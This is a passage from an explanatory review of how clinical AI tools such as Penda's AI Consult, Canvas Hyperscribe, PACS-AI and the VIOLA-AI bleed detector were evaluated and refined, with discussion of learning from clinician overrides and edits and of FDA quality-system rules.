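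In the first version, released in February 2024, officers pressed a button when they wanted advice. Obong'o and colleagues, in *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of consultations over eight months. They warned against relying on officers to ask for advice, because an officer who is wrong but confident sees no reason to ask for it.

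Officers rated the advice in 31% of cases, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that a panel of physicians later found actively harmful advice in 7.8% of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Penda's staff had found none in an earlier audit of 100 cases. At a rate of 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be less than one in a thousand. Either the advice had changed or, perhaps more likely, the two groups of reviewers had different ideas of what counts as harmful.

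Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it would run without officers having to ask. When an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
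| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the officer may open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

The clinical officer decides what to do, even after a red alert. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and advised her to check his heart. Through her stethoscope she heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She finds the tool's suggestions helpful about half the time.

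### What testing, surveys and shadowing changed

Several of Penda's early decisions worked badly when clinicians tried the tool. Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward, so Penda moved the check to the moment when the officer leaves a field. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of whatever the officer was still typing. The unfinished note could then produce another red alert, and the cycle could repeat, so engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks.

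The first design also had no green tick. Officers who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the tick to show they could carry on.

AI Consult's instructions describe what should trigger each colour of alert and give examples, without setting a numerical threshold. Changing the wording changes how often alerts appear. Penda made sure that missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, would trigger a red alert, but made the tool more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. Alerts about these gaps were reasonable, but satisfying them would have required officers to write far more detailed histories than Penda's clinics were used to.

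The tool went live on 30 January 2025, and Penda used the first month to find faults. In surveys and online discussions, officers reported problems that led Penda to rewrite the instructions, for example so that the tool would not recommend tests the clinics could not do.

Penda's staff also shadowed officers in every clinic and found a delay that testing had missed: when many officers worked at once, the model's answers came back too slowly to be useful. Engineers reworked the software until an answer took under three seconds on average. Some officers also wrote up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit. Retraining the model would not have solved either problem.

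### The "left in red" rate and the coaching built on it

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics and ran the tool in silent mode for the other half. The study ended on 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups they describe, of 20,589 and 18,990 visits, add up to 39,579.

To track how officers responded to alerts, Penda measured what it called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the record was red. Suppose an officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and gets a red alert. If the officer removes the drug, the tool checks again and probably returns green, so the visit does not count toward the rate. If the officer acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, the visit counts.

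In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits by officers with the tool ended with a red alert. The rate was about the same among officers who could not see the alerts, so showing the alerts was making little difference. Penda knew this only because it had run the tool in silent mode for the comparison group. It then reviewed a number of red alerts, found most of them sound, and concluded that officers were missing or ignoring good advice.

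From March, Penda tried to lower the "left in red" rate. It told each officer their rate and how it compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. A respected colleague in each clinic gave weekly coaching, and training sessions went through real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert. Managers publicly recognised officers and clinics that used the tool well. The rate fell to about 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The officers with the highest rates improved at first and then slipped back.

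A low rate means that officers ended up meeting the model's criteria, which is not always good for the patient. One officer complained that the tool kept marking injections red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. By the end of the study, the tenth of officers with the lowest rates were leaving no visits in red. That is a little worrying, because a later panel judged about 4% of red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and an officer who is proud of leaving no visits in red may follow those alerts too.

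Officers with the tool also became less likely to trigger a red alert when it first checked a part of the record. The share of their visits with at least one such alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the comparison group stayed at 45–50%. Since the first check comes before any advice on that part of the record, Korom and colleagues infer that officers had learned to avoid common mistakes. Some may instead have learned to write notes that avoid red alerts. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can turn an alert green without any change in the patient's care.

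### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March onwards, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. By the physicians' strict standard, roughly 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, compared with 49% of visits with it. For diagnostic errors, the shares were about 35% and 29%. The physicians often disagreed about which visits contained an error.

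The reductions were mostly larger after the coaching began.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that coaching works. The result is consistent with that, but the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, and coaching wasn't the only change. By March the tool was also faster, its instructions were better and officers had had a month's practice. To find out what the coaching added, Penda would have had to give every officer the tool and coach a random half of them.

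All the ratings came from written records, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. But the physicians also found fewer wrong main diagnoses and fewer inappropriate prescriptions, which longer notes alone would not easily explain. The median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which is a serious problem in a busy clinic.

When Penda telephoned patients eight days after a visit, 3.8% of those in the tool group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the comparison group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the drug they wanted.

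Among the cases Penda reviewed for safety, two patients had died, one in each group. The software had generated red alerts for both, but the officer in the comparison group could not see them. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen, treated early in the first month, when a fault in the software around the model sometimes kept red alerts from appearing on the screen. The model had correctly advised giving oxygen, but nobody knows whether the officer saw this advice.

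OpenAI paid for this study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. Several authors work for OpenAI, and most of the others work for Penda. The study randomly assigned officers and used raters who didn't know which group each visit came from. This reduces the room for bias, but both organisations had reasons to want a good result.

### A later randomised trial of the same tool

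OpenAI had a smaller role in a trial that began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. It gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis, and the Gates Foundation paid for the research. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

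Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the effect was not significant. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but expecting so large a reduction was optimistic. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

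The trial did confirm that records improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra minutes in the first study may be avoidable.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool. In 1,000 visits with red alerts, officers followed the advice fully in about 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and thought officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified in 72% of cases. People who favour adjustment will conclude that the model is good and that officers need coaching to use its advice. They may be right, but the trial did not compare coached officers with uncoached ones. The trial may also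 have underestimated what the tool can do, because officers in the comparison group may have kept what they had learned from using it earlier. Officers across the network had been able to use the first version in 2024, and some in the comparison group had probably used the second version as well.

### Hyperscribe: sorting complaints and fixing them

Penda learned much of what it needed by watching people work. Canvas Medical, an American company, relied more on clinicians' written feedback about Hyperscribe, its product that turns the conversation in a medical visit into entries in the patient's record. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, sorted 107 pieces of feedback from about three months of use into themes, with some falling under more than one.

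| Theme | Entries | An example | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or thin record entries | 42 | A treatment plan of one sentence | Changed how the software detects instructions in a conversation, rewrote prompts, allowed custom ones and taught customers to configure the product |
| Controls and workflow | 22 | No way to stop a paused recording | Added permanent play, pause and stop buttons and a status display |
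| Too much or too little detail | 18 | A near-transcript where the clinician wanted a summary | Let users give examples of the structure they prefer |
| Wrong speaker | 8 | A father's psychiatric problems recorded as the patient's | Told the model to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and changed the speech-to-text supplier |
| Praise | 26 | Better capture of allergies and medicines | Nothing to fix |

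Canvas made these changes without retraining a model, though it did replace one when it changed its speech-to-text supplier. The variety of the fixes is a good reason to read comments as well as count them. A clinician might give a thumbs-down because they can't stop a recording, which requires a new button, or because the treatment plan is thin, which requires a new prompt.

Error reports made up 79% of the feedback in September and 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues see this as a sign that the fixes worked. They may be right, but the share of comments that report errors can fall even when the tool makes just as many errors. Suppose that Hyperscribe made 100 errors in each month. In September, clinicians send 28 comments, of which 22 report errors (79%). By December, they have grown used to the errors and correct most of them without writing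 in. They send 20 comments, of which six report errors (30%). To measure the error rate, the company would have to check a random sample of notes from each month and divide the number of errors by the number of notes checked.

The evidence that particular faults disappeared is also thin. Shah and colleagues say that comments about speech being attributed to the wrong speaker all but stopped after a November release, but there were only eight such comments in the whole period. Clinicians who reviewed test cases for the company described many instances of the software recording a clinician's own anecdote as part of the patient's history.

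### Why the test scores rose

Those test cases give a steadier measure than comments, because every version of the software runs on the same cases. Canvas assembled 823 cases, most of them from real visits. For each case, two clinicians independently wrote criteria for a good note. The company then had seven versions of Hyperscribe write ten notes per case, and software scored the notes against the criteria.

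| Version | Main change | Median score | Lowest quarter of notes scored no more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Stricter format for entries | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Detecting instructions section by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer underlying models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Cheaper models for simpler steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
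| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The first three rounds of changes did not move the median. It rose by 11 points when Canvas switched to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Shah and colleagues conclude that better models contributed more than prompts or formats did. This fits poorly with the view that most failures come from how an organisation sets up and uses a tool. Canvas did no retraining, but it benefited from training by other companies, which was not based on its clinicians' complaints. If the newer models reached the live product during those three months, they may also explain part of the fall in complaints.

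The other changes may still have been useful. The section-by-section method raised the scores of the weakest notes, but not the median score. Scoring finished notes can't measure the benefit of a better stop button, and a general list of criteria may not reflect how one psychiatrist likes a plan laid out. Further progress will also be hard to see on these tests, since at least a quarter of the notes from version 5 onwards scored 100%.

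Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months building the tests, and none of that time went to reading feedback from live use. Shah and colleagues estimate that each set of criteria written by a clinician cost about $29.50. At that rate, the 3,108 sets that clinicians completed cost about $92,000, compared with about $25,000 for all the computing. Canvas can reuse the criteria, so testing another version costs it only about $3,600. A single clinic that wanted to check a change to its own prompt as carefully could hardly afford to build the criteria from scratch.

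### A form that asks for the reason

An easier way to find out what needs fixing is to ask for a reason whenever someone rejects an output. PACS-AI, an open-source platform that six Canadian hospitals have installed to run imaging models, has a short form on which clinicians can agree or disagree with a result, correct it, flag a poor image, and record why they are unsure and what they did next. A negative rating opens a fixed list of reasons. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes 638 ratings collected over 13 weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, 498 of them positive. The ratings covered 14.9% of the reports that the models produced.

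| Reason for a negative rating | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed an important finding | 41 |
| Disagreement over a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong set of images or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

Of the 140 complaints, 57 are about text, image selection or speed, and engineers could probably deal with many of these by changing the software around the models. Another 74 are about what the model found or measured. A different threshold might catch some of the missed findings but would also cause more false alarms. Others may need a better model, and people who want to train models on clinicians' corrections would start with those.

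Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than ordinary ones, so the proportions are only a rough guide. The form also misses failures that never produce a report to rate. Over about six weeks, the platform's log recorded 92 failures among the 607 jobs sent to the hospital's models, all because the study contained no images of the type the model needed.

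## The view that overrides and corrections should train the model

When a doctor rejects a tool's recommendation and orders something else, or a radiologist redraws its outline of a bleed, their answer is often better than the tool's. People who hold a fourth view want to train the model on those answers, because a new threshold or a clearer screen does little for a model that has never learned to recognise a certain kind of bleed.

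In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that AI tools should learn from overrides, which hospitals usually treat as a sign that a tool is failing. They see each override as an expert's stated preference between two actions for a particular patient. Annotators who compare chatbot answers also state preferences, but a clinician has medical training, the choice affects a real patient, and someone can later check how that patient fared. Overrides are also plentiful. One review they cite found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug alerts, depending on the study. By the paper's rough estimate, 50 clinicians who each look after 200 chronically ill patients would respond to at least half a million recommendations in six months, without anyone having to hire annotators.

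### How a model learns from choices

Preference learning infers the values that best explain people's choices. Here it can use the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train chatbots. Suppose 100 doctors can either start a drug or refer the patient to a specialist, and 73 start the drug. The best-fitting value for the drug is then one point higher than the value for the referral. With enough choices about different patients, the software can fit a reward model that scores each action from the patient's record. The tool then recommends the action with the highest score.

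Singh and colleagues think this method is wrong to count every clinician's choice equally. They imagine three clinicians who each see a recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that guidelines recommend for many people with heart failure. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the guideline but has never started the drug alone, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third accepts because she accepts 95% of what the tool recommends. A simple count is two to one for the drug, but only the experienced doctor's response provides much evidence about whether it suits this patient.

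Their formula therefore includes the clinician's skill:

P(accept) = σ(β × (value of the recommendation − value of the default action)), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

The default action is what would happen without the recommendation, which here is a referral. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which the Bradley–Terry model also uses. κ is the clinician's skill in the relevant area of medicine, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β rises with κ. A clinician with a β near zero chooses almost at random, while one with a high β nearly always picks the better action.

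Singh and colleagues don't give numbers for β₀ and β₁. The table uses 0.5 for β₀ and 3 for β₁, and compares a recommendation that is one point better than the default with one that is one point worse.

| Skill κ | β | Chance of accepting the better recommendation | Chance of accepting the worse one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 69% | 31% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 to 1 |
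| 0.9 | 3.2 | 96% | 4% | 25 to 1 |

The ratio measures how strongly an acceptance counts as evidence that the recommendation is better. If the recommendation is initially equally likely to be better or worse, one acceptance from a clinician with a skill of 0.9 raises the probability that it is better from 50% to 96%. An acceptance from a clinician with a skill of 0.1 raises it to only 69%, and four of those provide as much evidence as one from the more skilled clinician. Overrides count against the recommendation in the same proportions.

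A clinician who changes a recommendation gives the model more information than one who only rejects it. Halving a dose, for example, suggests that the drug was right but the dose was too high. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) offers some support for recording the clinician's alternative as well as the rejection, although its corrections guided an AI tool within a single case and did not train it. The paper reports that structured corrections fixed 67% to 79% of the tool's first errors, depending on the source of the cases, while bare rejections fixed only 16% to 32%. But new and potentially harmful problems followed 28% to 33% of the structured corrections, compared with 16% to 25% of the bare rejections.

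### Five kinds of override

Some overrides aren't really preferences. Singh and colleagues distinguish five kinds, each of which should lead to a different change.

| Kind | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient mentions having stopped a medicine, and the record doesn't show it | The information the model receives |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor sees the same record and declines the drug because of the patient's potassium level | The reward model |
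| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing; the override stays out of the training data |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug | The local rules the model takes into account |
| Capability | The nurse practitioner has never started the drug | The estimate of his skill, and the help the tool gives him |

Only overrides based on judgment count fully in training the reward model. The tool would keep recommending the drug to the nurse practitioner and would help him prescribe it. It might show that his patient's kidney and potassium results are in range, propose a dose and remind him to repeat the blood tests on day 14.

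### Losing a correct but difficult treatment

Singh and colleagues worry most about overrides that come from a lack of skill. In one of their examples, 35 of 50 primary care doctors decline to start the heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to manage it. The other 15 are 30% of the group, and σ(−0.85) is about 30%, so software that counts every response equally would score the drug about 0.85 points below a referral and stop recommending it. If the drug was right for these patients, they would lose a good treatment because their doctors needed help with it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

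Weighting each response by β can prevent this. Singh and colleagues suppose that the doctors who decline have a skill of about 0.2. With the numbers used above, each of their overrides has a weight of 1.1, for a total of 38.5. If the 15 doctors who accept have a skill of 0.9, each acceptance has a weight of 3.2, for a total of 48, and the tool keeps recommending the drug. But if their skill is only 0.6, their total is 34.5 and the tool drops the drug. The method therefore works only if the skill estimates are good and skilled doctors' responses get enough extra weight.

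The formula also fits the example badly. Whenever the drug is better than a referral, the formula gives every clinician more than a 50% chance of accepting it, because low skill makes choices more random without tilting them against the drug. Yet in another of the paper's examples, mid-career nurse practitioners override the recommendation 55% of the time and early-career ones 80%. Someone who always refers because starting the drug feels risky isn't choosing at random. The formula would need a separate term for how hard the action is to represent this, so that the chance of accepting a good but difficult recommendation could fall below half.

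If the tool wrongly stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so their responses can't reveal the mistake. Singh and colleagues describe a clinic whose staff have learned to send too few patients to cardiologists. The staff's overrides train the tool to suggest fewer referrals. Some patients who needed a referral get worse, but nobody connects this with the missing recommendation, and the low override rate looks like success. Singh and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor what the tool has stopped recommending and compare it with guidelines.

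### When skill and disagreement look alike

Clinicians don't usually say which of the five kinds an override belongs to, so software has to infer it. The method uses what the clinician did instead, how that clinician has responded before, and what skilled colleagues do with the same recommendation. A switch to a similar drug suggests judgment or missing information. A referral suggests a local rule or a lack of skill, though an experienced doctor may have a good reason to refer.

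The tool could ask for a reason, as the form at the Montreal Heart Institute does. Singh and colleagues suggest "not comfortable initiating" as one of the options. They also propose a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians lack which skills, so a nurse practitioner who knows about it may prefer to click "patient preference".

Skill is even harder to infer. The software starts with a rough guess at each clinician's skill based on credentials and experience. It then updates that estimate according to how well the reward model predicts the clinician's choices, refits the reward model with more weight on the clinicians it rated as more skilled, and repeats both steps. Clinicians who agree with the model therefore tend to get high scores, whether or not the model is right.

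This can give careless clinicians more weight than careful ones. Suppose the reward model scores every recommendation one point above the default. With the same β₀ and β₁ as before, a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought gets a skill score of 0.81. A careful colleague who accepts 80% gets 0.30, so her responses have less than half as much weight. If she was right to decline the other 20%, her good judgment has lowered her skill score.

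Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and propose checking the model against patients' outcomes. If the actions the model rates higher go with worse outcomes, they say, developers should discard the model and start again. But this comparison can mislead, because doctors may override more often for sicker patients and using the tool can itself alter outcomes. Singh and colleagues name methods that developers would need to separate causation from correlation, but do not work them out. They also warn that if skilled clinicians share a bad habit, giving those clinicians more weight will teach it to the model faster. The same applies to unjustified differences in how clinicians treat minority patients, and the method does not yet have a safeguard against that.

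Singh and Gupta lead Altitude, a company that sells a platform for improving the performance of clinicians, particularly nurse practitioners. The method grew out of the company's work at a single deployment. Singh and colleagues write that validation is under way but report no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the skill estimates are accurate or whether patients do better. They also argue that overrides are worth learning from only where clinics earn more for better outcomes, citing the US government's ACCESS payment model as the clearest example. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, lists Altitude among the applicants it has accepted for ACCESS, so the company has a commercial interest in that argument.

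### Retraining a brain-bleed detector in Oslo

Corrections to a model's reading of a scan are easier to learn from than overrides of its treatment recommendations. When a radiologist redraws the outline of a bleed, other radiologists can check the new outline against the same image. A treatment override can depend on how confident the clinician is in managing a particular drug.

*Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes a bleed detector developed at Oslo University Hospital. Over three months in 2024, 2,167 patients had head CT scans at two sites in Oslo. Radiologists reviewed the detector's results on screen and marked missed bleeds, false alarms and badly drawn outlines. The developers then added 40 corrected scans to the training data of version 2 to make version 3. They compared the versions on bleeds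 from the three-month study and on a "hold-out" set that they had kept out of training. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Study test: bleeds found, of 154 | 128 | 139 |
| Study test: scans without a bleed correctly cleared, of 150 | 133 | 134 |
| Hold-out test: bleeds found, of 70 | 69 | 70 |
| Hold-out test: scans without a bleed correctly cleared, of 150 | 141 | 135 |

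Version 3 found 11 more bleeds than version 2 after training on only 40 corrected scans, but it may have been tested on some of those same scans. The 40 came from the same platform during the study, and some showed bleeds that earlier versions had missed. Liu and colleagues do not say that they kept these scans out of the 154 used for testing. Version 2 missed 26 of the 154. If 11 of those were among the 40, version 3 may have improved only on scans it had already seen. The hold-out test does little to settle this because it had almost no room to show a gain.

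The false-alarm counts are also inconsistent. Both tests used the same 150 scans without a bleed, so each version should have cleared the same number in both. Version 2 cleared 133 in one and 141 in the other, perhaps because the developers used different thresholds. Retraining therefore removed one false alarm or added six, depending on the test. In their summary, Liu and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 79.2% to 90.3% and credit the radiologists' feedback. But the first part of that rise, from 79.2% in version 1 to 83.1% in version 2, came from adding public scans and other hospital data.

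Even a careful correction may keep some of the tool's mistakes, because the doctor starts from the tool's draft. In *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied software that outlines tumours and nearby organs before radiotherapy at a Beijing cancer hospital. They measured how closely the software's outlines overlapped with the doctors' final ones, where 1 is a perfect match. For organs, the score was 0.80 when doctors drew by hand and 0.88, in different patients, when doctors started from the software's draft. The draft may have helped the doctors, since those who started from it in a separate test came closer to the reference outlines than those who drew by hand. But if a doctor leaves a mistake in the draft, a model trained on the final outline will learn that mistake as though the doctor had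 drawn it.

Some developers select which corrections to use. The system in *Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* adds a clinician's outline to the training data only if its overlap with the model's outline scores below a set threshold, such as 0.94. This filters out small touch-ups. It can't detect an error that the clinician accepted, because the two outlines then match.

### Training on edited notes

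Doctors who use AI to draft notes and letters produce far more edits than radiologists produce corrected scans. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three ways to train a model on edits. Developers can train the model to imitate the edited text, train it to prefer the edited text to the draft, or score each draft by how little the user changed it.

All three can pick up habits that have little to do with quality. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that specialty did not fully explain why some clinicians edited AI drafts more heavily than others. A draft may therefore score low only because the doctor who received it edits heavily. A model trained by imitation can also learn doctors' mistakes. In *Editing with AI* (2025), researchers reviewed answers that doctors had edited by hand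 and found nine with informal phrasing, punctuation errors or grammatical mistakes.

A more serious problem is that doctors often add information the model had no way of knowing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 patient visits in which clinicians edited notes drafted by Abridge's note-writing software. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support. The estimate is rough. Software flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers read 20 of those and judged 80% of the flags correct. With so few notes read, the share of all notes that were correctly flagged could plausibly be between a third and a half.

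Such an edit may be accurate. Suppose a doctor adds a blood result that arrived after the software wrote its draft. If the model trains on the edited note, it learns that similar notes contain a blood result, and next time it may make one up. Singh and colleagues would class the edit as missing information and give the model access to the blood results without changing what it has learned about writing notes.

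Real edits aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues made edits they could share to test the danger. They had three small language models summarise hospital stays from a public collection of records. A larger model, GPT-5.5, then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written at the time. The researchers trained the small models to imitate the edited versions. They scored the new summaries from 0 to 1 for how well their medical terms matched the clinicians', and from 1 to 5 for accuracy.

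| Model | Match with the clinician's summary, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

After training, all three models wrote summaries that looked more like a clinician's but contained more unsupported claims. A company that measured only how similar the summaries were to a clinician's would have counted the training as a success.

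Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 check each edit against the patient's earlier notes and undo the medical edits that those notes did not support. Models trained on the remaining edits still matched the clinicians' summaries better than the untrained models did, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight of the ten, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the summary from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on the filtered edits produced a summary as good as the untrained model's, or better, in nine. Ten stays is a small sample, and real doctors may edit differently from GPT-5.5, but the result supports Singh and colleagues' advice to sort overrides before training on them.

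Jeong and colleagues also confirm that sorting edits is difficult. They tried removing personal edits too, such as a doctor's preference for bullet points. GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners on whether an edit was personal or generally useful in only 13 of 25 cases, and the nurse practitioners were unanimous in only 16. Removing these edits made two of the three models match the clinicians' summaries less well, so some of the edits were probably useful to more than one doctor. Developers could instead use personal edits to fit the tool to each doctor. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for doing this with replies to patients' messages. However, if every doctor had a separately trained model, a hospital would have many versions to test, and a regulator might have many to approve where the law requires approval of changes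 to a model.

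## The view that feedback should change a tool only through formal approval

People who hold a fifth view want staff to report every problem they see, but don't want a report to change the tool until someone has investigated it, tested the proposed change and approved it in writing. Their main argument is that test results apply only to the version of the tool that was tested. If a manufacturer finds that its bleed detector catches 92% of bleeds, and then retrains the model or moves its threshold, doctors no longer know how often the detector is right.

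Supporters of this view also treat a complaint as an allegation. A radiologist who reports a missed bleed knows about one scan at one hospital, while a new version goes to every hospital that uses the software, including those where the old version worked well. Supporters therefore argue that the complaint should be recorded and an investigator should establish what went wrong. The manufacturer should then test any change before releasing it, and record what it changed and why. If the new version is worse, that record helps the manufacturer find the change responsible and undo it.

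### One complaint's route through a manufacturer

Makers of medical devices are already supposed to work this way. Each must have a quality system, a set of written procedures for designing, checking and correcting its products. Since February 2026, the US rules for these systems have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485.

Suppose a radiologist phones the manufacturer of a bleed detector to report that the software marked a head scan as clear, but she found a thin bleed along the inside of the skull. Her call is a complaint because the standard's definition of a complaint includes oral reports that a device performed badly. An employee records the date, the hospital, the software version and what happened, and asks for the scan. If the radiologist had only overridden the software on her own screen, the manufacturer might never have heard about the missed bleed.

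The manufacturer must then decide whether to tell the FDA. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. A malfunction counts if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, and the manufacturer usually has 30 days to report it. In this case the radiologist caught the bleed and the patient wasn't harmed, so the manufacturer has to work out whether the software malfunctioned. This is hard to judge for an AI tool because a detector that finds 92% of bleeds is expected to miss 8%, so one miss doesn't show that anything is broken.

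The investigator therefore asks for more cases. The same scanner, which the hospital installed in the spring, has imaged 60 confirmed bleeds, and the software missed 12 of them. If the true miss rate were 8%, the chance of 12 or more misses would be about 1 in 400. The manufacturer now has good evidence of a malfunction and reports it.

It still needs to find the cause. Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (CAPA stands for corrective and preventive action) warns that a failure may need to be fixed somewhere other than where it appears. The hospital might be sending the software the wrong set of images, in which case retraining the software wouldn't help. Here, the investigator finds that the new scanner smooths its images, which blurs thin bleeds, and that the training data contained no images like these.

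Quality systems distinguish a correction, which deals with the immediate problem, from a corrective action, which removes its cause. If a model makes errors on the smoothed images from one type of scanner, the manufacturer warns every hospital with that scanner as a correction and retrains the model on smoothed images as a corrective action.

After releasing the new version, the manufacturer has to check that it worked. The manufacturer could count misses among the next 60 bleeds on that scanner, since a fall in complaints would prove little, as with Hyperscribe. If the software still missed 20% of bleeds, the chance of seeing five or fewer misses would be only about 1%.

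### The industry's case for the existing rules

Device makers argue that this process makes special rules for AI unnecessary. In 2025, the FDA asked how it should measure the performance of AI devices in use. *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs, reports several of the answers. AdvaMed, a trade association, said the FDA should build on existing quality systems instead of creating a new framework for AI. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed the parts of ISO 13485 that already apply to every device: monitoring feedback, handling complaints, controlling products that don't meet their specifications, and making improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints.

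The argument is strong on how complaints are handled but weaker on whether they arrive at all. The investigator in the example needed statistics and access to scans, but no new legal duty. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but nobody complains about a bleed that both the software and the radiologist missed. Device logs would help find such misses only if someone compared them with later diagnoses.

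The American Hospital Association raised a related objection, telling the FDA that the form for reporting harm has categories for malfunction, injury and death but nothing specific to AI. It asked for changes that would address bias, invented output and drift. RAPS also reports that complaint handling and feedback are among the top problems inspectors have recorded under the new quality-system rules. Those findings cover devices of every kind and suggest that the FDA enforces the rules and that many companies don't follow them well.

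### The predetermined change control plan

A quality system governs how a manufacturer makes a change, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally also needs a new application to the FDA. Applying every time would be slow for a manufacturer that wants to retrain a model twice a year. Since December 2022, US law has therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan's methods.

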